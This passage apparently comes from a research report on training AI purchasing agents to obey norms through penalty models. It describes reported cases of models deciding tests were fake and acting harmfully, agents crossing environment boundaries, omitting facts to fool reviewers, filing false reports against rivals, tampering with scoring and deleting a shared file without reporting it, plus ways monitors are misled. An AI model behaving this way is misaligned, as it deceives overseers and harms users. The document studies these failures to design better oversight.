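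The replays in these experiments were simulations, so a model that treated them as simulations was correct, and this limitation is hard to avoid. In 150 runs of a new exercise that Anthropic built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, and in all of those it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. The exercises also asked the models to hack something, which a purchasing agent would never have to do. But Mythos 5 was also reckless in work that didn't involve hacking. When Anthropic gave it ordinary software and data tasks that it could not complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, it tried to cross in about 60% of runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, never tried.

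### Keeping the judgment separate from the agent

If a model judges a case well when asked directly but badly during a task, developers can have a separate model do the judging. The hospital could require its agent to submit every order to a penalty model that receives only the rule, the order and the supplier's file. The penalty model would apply the norm to every order, even when the agent had not, so what the agent had learned about the norm would matter less.

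The penalty model's input should exclude the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Developers also have to choose the question carefully. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation to access the system, it said yes in 75% of its answers. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's systems, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. Similarly, for a glove order, the penalty model could guess the answer to "Is this supplier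 certified?", but would have to look for a certificate to answer "Which certificate covers this order, and when does it expire?"

### How often models suspect a test

An agent that can distinguish imagined orders from real ones may learn to behave well only when the orders are imagined, even without deception. Penalties in a simulation affect its real behaviour only to the extent that it treats the two situations alike.

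Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion. A model may do more harm if it thinks its surroundings are fake, because it sees no victims, but less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. In 100 simulated hacking scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other six models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 32% of runs. That figure may therefore overstate how often it would do so on the real internet, though the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

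Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more readily. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in 2% of runs, although it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of its answers when researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

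Awareness of being tested has increased further in Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model. Anthropic measured the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity linked the belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the system card that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much these choices changed or in which direction. The objection is a good one, because a model that always suspects a test but behaves the same regardless would be no problem for training on hypothetical cases.

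Training itself can teach a model that its behaviour in simulations doesn't matter. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. Most of these episodes came from tasks on imitation websites and applications, and faults had left some of the tasks without their intended solution. After its assigned target shut down, the internal research model gave up within four turns every time the researchers offered it a way to end the task without penalty. The hospital's developers should therefore give every imagined task either a lawful solution or an honest way to report failure. They should also penalise violations in a simulation even when the agent correctly recognises that it is in one.

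### Checking against a small real sample

Defenders of hypothetical training could argue that developers can make the imagined cases realistic. In November 2025, UK AISI described a simulator it had built to imitate a coding agent working inside an AI company. The researchers took anonymous tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, ran summaries of them through the simulator, and tested whether models could distinguish the results from records of real use. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reports that none of the tested models could do so reliably. But models released since then may be better at it, and realism would not have been enough for Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet and explained away the evidence that it was real.

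Developers can also compare imagined cases with a small number of real ones. Suppose the hospital picks 300 real orders and simulates a copy of each from the same starting facts. Comparing the simulated replies and delivery dates with the actual ones measures the simulator's error, including how fast it grows from one step to the next. To test whether people judge real and simulated orders differently, one overseer can label each real order before it goes out while another labels the copy. Some disagreement is expected even without simulation, because two overseers looking at the same real order sometimes disagree. If they do so on 4% of orders, and the labels for real orders and their copies disagree on 5%, only the extra 1% could come from the simulation. With 300 orders, the margin of error on this difference is about three percentage points, so the check would reveal only a large problem.

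Almost all of those orders would be lawful. If one order in 10,000 is a violation, the chance of finding at least one among 300 is about 3%. The check would therefore measure how often hypothetical labels lead to false alarms, but would provide almost no information about missed violations. To estimate how often violations are missed, the hospital could take 50 past cases in which a regulator ruled against a buyer, remove the names and outcomes, and present them to overseers as hypothetical orders. If the overseers marked 48 as forbidden, the true rate at which they recognise violations like these would probably be between 86% and 99%. The rate for all violations could be lower, because cases that reached a regulator may be easier to recognise than those that nobody noticed.

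Testing the agent's own behaviour requires giving it a chance to break the rule in the live system. The hospital could set up a fake supplier that offers cheap gloves without a certificate, and cancel any order before paying. If the agent accepted 1% of such offers in simulation but 10% in the live system, the penalties it learned from imagined cases would not be controlling its real purchases. The developers could then repeat the offers, telling the agent in half of them that it was in a test and changing nothing else. The difference between the halves would measure how much suspicion affects its behaviour, which is the figure that cheema asks Anthropic to publish.

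## Whether agents learn to comply or to escape the penalty

Even an agent that treats simulated and live orders alike may have learned the wrong lesson from its penalties. The hospital's developers want it to learn "do not buy uncertified gloves". But the same training could teach it "do not let the reviewer find out that the gloves are uncertified", because following either rule would avoid every penalty her labels can produce.

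Optimists think the difference between complying and escaping the penalty rarely matters, because if reviewers and penalty models catch most violations, obeying the rule is the easiest way to score well, and agents will seldom find a better strategy during training. Pessimists reply that training rewards whatever the penalty model scores as safe, including violations it misses, and that more capable agents will find more of these.

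### How training finds the mistakes

Suppose a penalty model recognises 999 of every 1,000 illegal plans and scores the other as safe. An agent that tries one illegal plan has a 0.1% chance of getting it past the model. If the agent tries 5,000 different illegal plans during training, and the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The reward for that plan then makes similar plans more likely, as happened when the Road Runner agent found the corner that its Blocker considered safe. A low error rate on randomly chosen plans is therefore weak evidence that the model will catch the illegal plans a trained agent chooses.

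The labels also have gaps, because a reviewer can judge only what she sees. Suppose the agent sends her a short summary of each order. One order would save $20,000, but the supplier's certificate will expire the day before delivery, and the penalty for a violation is $40,000. In some training runs the summary includes the expiry date, so the reviewer forbids the order and it scores $20,000 − $40,000 = −$20,000. In others the summary omits the date, so she allows the order and it scores $20,000. Training then makes the agent more likely to omit expiry dates, even if it never intended to deceive. A penalty model trained on her labels will learn that such orders are safe.

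A larger penalty would solve the problem if the reviewer missed violations at random, but not if the agent can tell in advance which ones she will miss. Suppose she catches every uncertified order when she has the supplier's file, but the file is missing from her screen for one order in ten, and the agent knows which ones. Each order offers the same saving of 20.

| When the agent buys uncertified gloves | Average score with a penalty of 40 | Average score with a penalty of 400 |
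|---|---|---|
| Always | −16 | −340 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only when the file is missing | 2 | 2 |

The agent does best by breaking the rule only when the file is missing, however large the penalty.

### Hiding knowledge from a judge

Penalties based on predicted rulings give an agent another reason to hide information, because the law often treats a deliberate violation more harshly than an honest mistake. O'Keefe warned in 2022 that a sufficiently capable agent could probably reduce its expected legal liability just by hiding what it knew, intended or did.

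The agent could also avoid finding out whether an action breaks a norm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a supplier's certificate doesn't cover surgery. The fine is $40,000 if the agent knew this and $10,000 if it made an honest mistake. An agent that reads the certificate and cancels the order if it is invalid saves $20,000 70% of the time, an average of $14,000. An agent that never reads it saves $20,000 every time and expects to pay $3,000 in fines, which leaves $17,000. Training on these penalties would discourage the agent from checking. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they first have to discover that it was deliberate. Idealised adjudication assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts, but this removes the incentive to stay ignorant only if the penalty model gets those facts from somewhere other than the agent.

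Developers could instead try to work out what a reviewer believed when she gave a label. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Reviewers watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a reviewer believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as approval of grasping rather than of what the hand actually did.

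Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features. Its true value to the reviewer, and the feedback she gives, are

value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

feedback = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

where R is how much she likes or dislikes a feature, λ is how far the feature is present, and ε is how far she believes it is present. For the glove order, the features might be "saves $20,000", with an R of 20, and "has no valid certificate", with an R of −40. If the agent omits the expiry date, the reviewer sees only the saving and gives feedback of 20, although the order's true value to her is 20 − 40 = −20. Developers who knew her beliefs would conclude only that she likes saving money. To learn the −40, they would need labels on other orders where she knew that the certificate was invalid. If the agent had hidden every invalid certificate, her labels could not reveal how much she minded.

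The paper proves that developers can fully recover the reviewer's values if her beliefs, taken across everything she observes, cover the combinations of features that can occur. The developers also need a good enough model of her beliefs, which Lang and Forré suggest building from large pretrained models. The paper does not test this result in experiments.

### Byrnes's argument that hidden violations teach deception

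Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that better labels will not solve the problem. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. A penalty model that reads purchase orders and supplier files would fit this definition.

Byrnes argues that a penalty for stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught stealing. An agent can learn a rule from penalties only by sometimes breaking it, and no judge catches every violation. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently but "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. He expects the second rule to become the agent's motive and to generalise badly. A capable agent would seem cooperative while looking for a chance to do something far worse, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet.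 He is mainly concerned with future systems that get their abilities from powerful reinforcement learning, and accepts that today's language models get most of theirs from initial training on text.

One objection is that developers can set traps, such as the hospital's fake supplier, and penalise the agent whenever it falls for one. Byrnes replies by comparing the agent to a prisoner punished for several failed escapes. If a riot leaves the gate open and a bus is waiting to take prisoners abroad, he will leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but did not stop him wanting to escape. Another objection is that training should favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than the same rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs easily learn exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.

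A reader of the essay answered that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit them systematically, and that they could improve along with the agent if each generation of trusted AI assistants helped to oversee the next. The glove example supports this reply up to a point, since no policy beats compliance when misses are random and the penalty is large enough. Byrnes concedes that such assistants might stop an agent from drifting far, but he still thinks a few rewarded violations would be enough to create the wrong desire, much as a child who enjoys climbing trees may come to want to go into space.

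The same reader points out that training can reward a secret plan only if the plan succeeds within the period the reward covers, which is currently short. Byrnes replies that people make plans lasting decades without ever having been rewarded over such a long period. Another reader expects the period covered by the reward to grow to a year or more as companies train agents on longer tasks.

Byrnes sees more promise in some rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent, as he thinks human social instincts do. But a third reader objected that an agent might also learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agrees.

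His conclusion that such training is bound to fail is stronger than his argument supports. The argument depends on how an agent generalises from small unpunished violations, and nobody has tested that on the future systems he describes. But it does show that developers need to measure whether an agent's violations are concentrated where its judge cannot detect them.

### Agents that turn enforcement against their rivals

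An agent can also misuse the system that hands out penalties. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt simulated communities of competing language-model agents that could report violations. The agents marketed products on social media in one simulation, ran rival chatbot services in another, and fished from a shared lake in the third. The researchers based the norms on real documents, such as Meta's advertising rules.

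Half of the agents in each community were "bad". The researchers made some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by prompting the model to win at all costs or to misuse reports. In the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, those trained on bad data also filed many false reports, though nobody had trained or told them to, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors. The system in these simulations removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the reports from agents trained on bad data were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because an agent that overfishes leaves less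 for everyone else, whereas in the other two simulations removing any rival helps.

The researchers then tested four improvements. One had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. Another also removed the reporter if the check failed. The other two gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + F)

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, and F depends on the number it rejected. Every agent starts at 2/3. A report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused agent, and the system checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an unreliable one needs repeated reports or support from others.

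In the basic version, F is the number of rejected reports. An agent with ten confirmed and ten rejected reports has a reliability of 12/23, or 0.52, so it can hide its false reports among honest ones. In the escalating version, each rejected report costs more than the last:

F = k × (1 + 2 + 3 + …)

with one term for each rejected report. If k is 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 12/178, or 0.07, and it would need ten reports to trigger one check.

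The table shows how well each system removed violators without removing compliant agents. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The "lowest" column gives each system's lowest score across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

| System | Marketing, bad training data | Chatbots, bad training data | Fishing, bad training data | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
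| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters sometimes worked better, scoring 6.83 against chatbot agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

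These results matter for any plan to have purchasing agents enforce norms on each other. If a platform suspended every hospital accused of requesting sham bids, a supplier's agent could accuse a hospital that had stopped buying from it. The study doesn't show whether penalties teach agents to comply, because the researchers removed offenders instead of retraining them. They also deliberately made half of the agents bad. But Ye and Steinhardt cite earlier work in which models became broadly misaligned just from learning to exploit flawed rewards, so bad agents could also arise by accident.

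### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermined its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

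Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that, on average, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate, according to Faisal, was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences, even between models from one company, are evidence against the view that modern training makes frequent cheating inevitable. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate does not prove that it has learned the norms, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and the benchmark counts only the cheating that its checks detect.

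In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cases. All five leading models in the institute's hacking tests took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the models were asked about it afterwards, fewer than half of their answers described the shortcuts as wrong.

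Explicit bans reduce cheating but can change its form. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of all 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With no ban, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Models also searched the web for answers less and probed the test's infrastructure more. At the hospital, a ban on one way of hiding certificates might similarly lead the agent to use another.

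### Retraining on fresh cases

The usual remedy is to look for violations by the trained agent, label them and retrain the penalty model. This worked for Road Runner, and regular retraining also kept Ye and Benton's AI judge useful. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the general practice of finding bad behaviour and changing the reward to discourage it "patching". They point out that it works only when the overseer can detect the behaviour.

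Suppose the hospital's agent has ten ways of getting an illegal order approved, and reviewers can recognise eight of them. After enough retraining, the agent uses only the other two. The reviewers then find no violations, and the developers may conclude that the agent has learned the rule. Worse, if the reviewers label the remaining violations as lawful, each round of retraining reinforces the penalty model's error.

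Fresh labels are therefore most useful when the reviewer has information that the agent did not choose, such as the regulator's register and the delivery note. At an hour per order and $86 an hour, auditing 200 orders would cost $17,200. Half could be the agent's most profitable orders, where exploited mistakes are likely to be concentrated, and the rest a random sample. Developers should also be careful about which evidence they base penalties on, since penalising a model's visible reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning.

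### Rewarding foresight instead of outcomes

Some violations are hard to detect because each step looks acceptable on its own. For example, an agent might write the specification for a glove contract and then choose the best bid that meets it. If its reward depends on how much money the chosen bid saves, it may learn to write a specification so loose that unsuitable gloves qualify.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training method that removes the reward for such plans even if nobody can detect them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for its own reward and for those that follow. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, gives a step credit only for

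rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the step's own reward and aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful. At the hospital, a reviewer would score the specification before any bids arrived, and the later saving would add nothing to that score.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In one, a Gemini language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for making the tests valid and correct, but not for making them thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests, so its measured score rose while its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same feedback and produced lower measured scores but better code.

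In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor hardly ever found nationality in the rewritten text. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

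The last experiment used a simple game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. Using the researchers' published data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and an ideal overseer never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

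A real overseer would be less reliable, so Heath replaced the ideal one with two models, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict cheating. The best version of this agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It is therefore still unclear whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly do the task may also be unable to cheat.

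MONA also fails if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the decision from each rewritten application, then scored the application by the outcome. The agent soon learned to pass nationality on to that model. The hospital's reviewer would therefore have to judge a specification by whether it seemed sensible, not by how much money it later saved.

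MONA does not prevent violations that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that recognised the expected tests and returned stored answers. Leaving an expiry date out of a summary is also a single step, so MONA would still reward the purchasing agent for it. MONA would work better against splitting one large purchase into ten, because the first small order would earn no reward from the nine that followed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as overseers can judge accurately, and using other methods against the violations that remain.

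The drawback of MONA is that an agent cannot learn good plans that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not teach an agent to play that move. Byrnes rejects the method mainly because he expects it to limit agents' abilities too much. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems and would improve monitoring first. The drawback should matter less for purchasing than for Go, since a hospital has to be able to explain its contracts to a regulator anyway.
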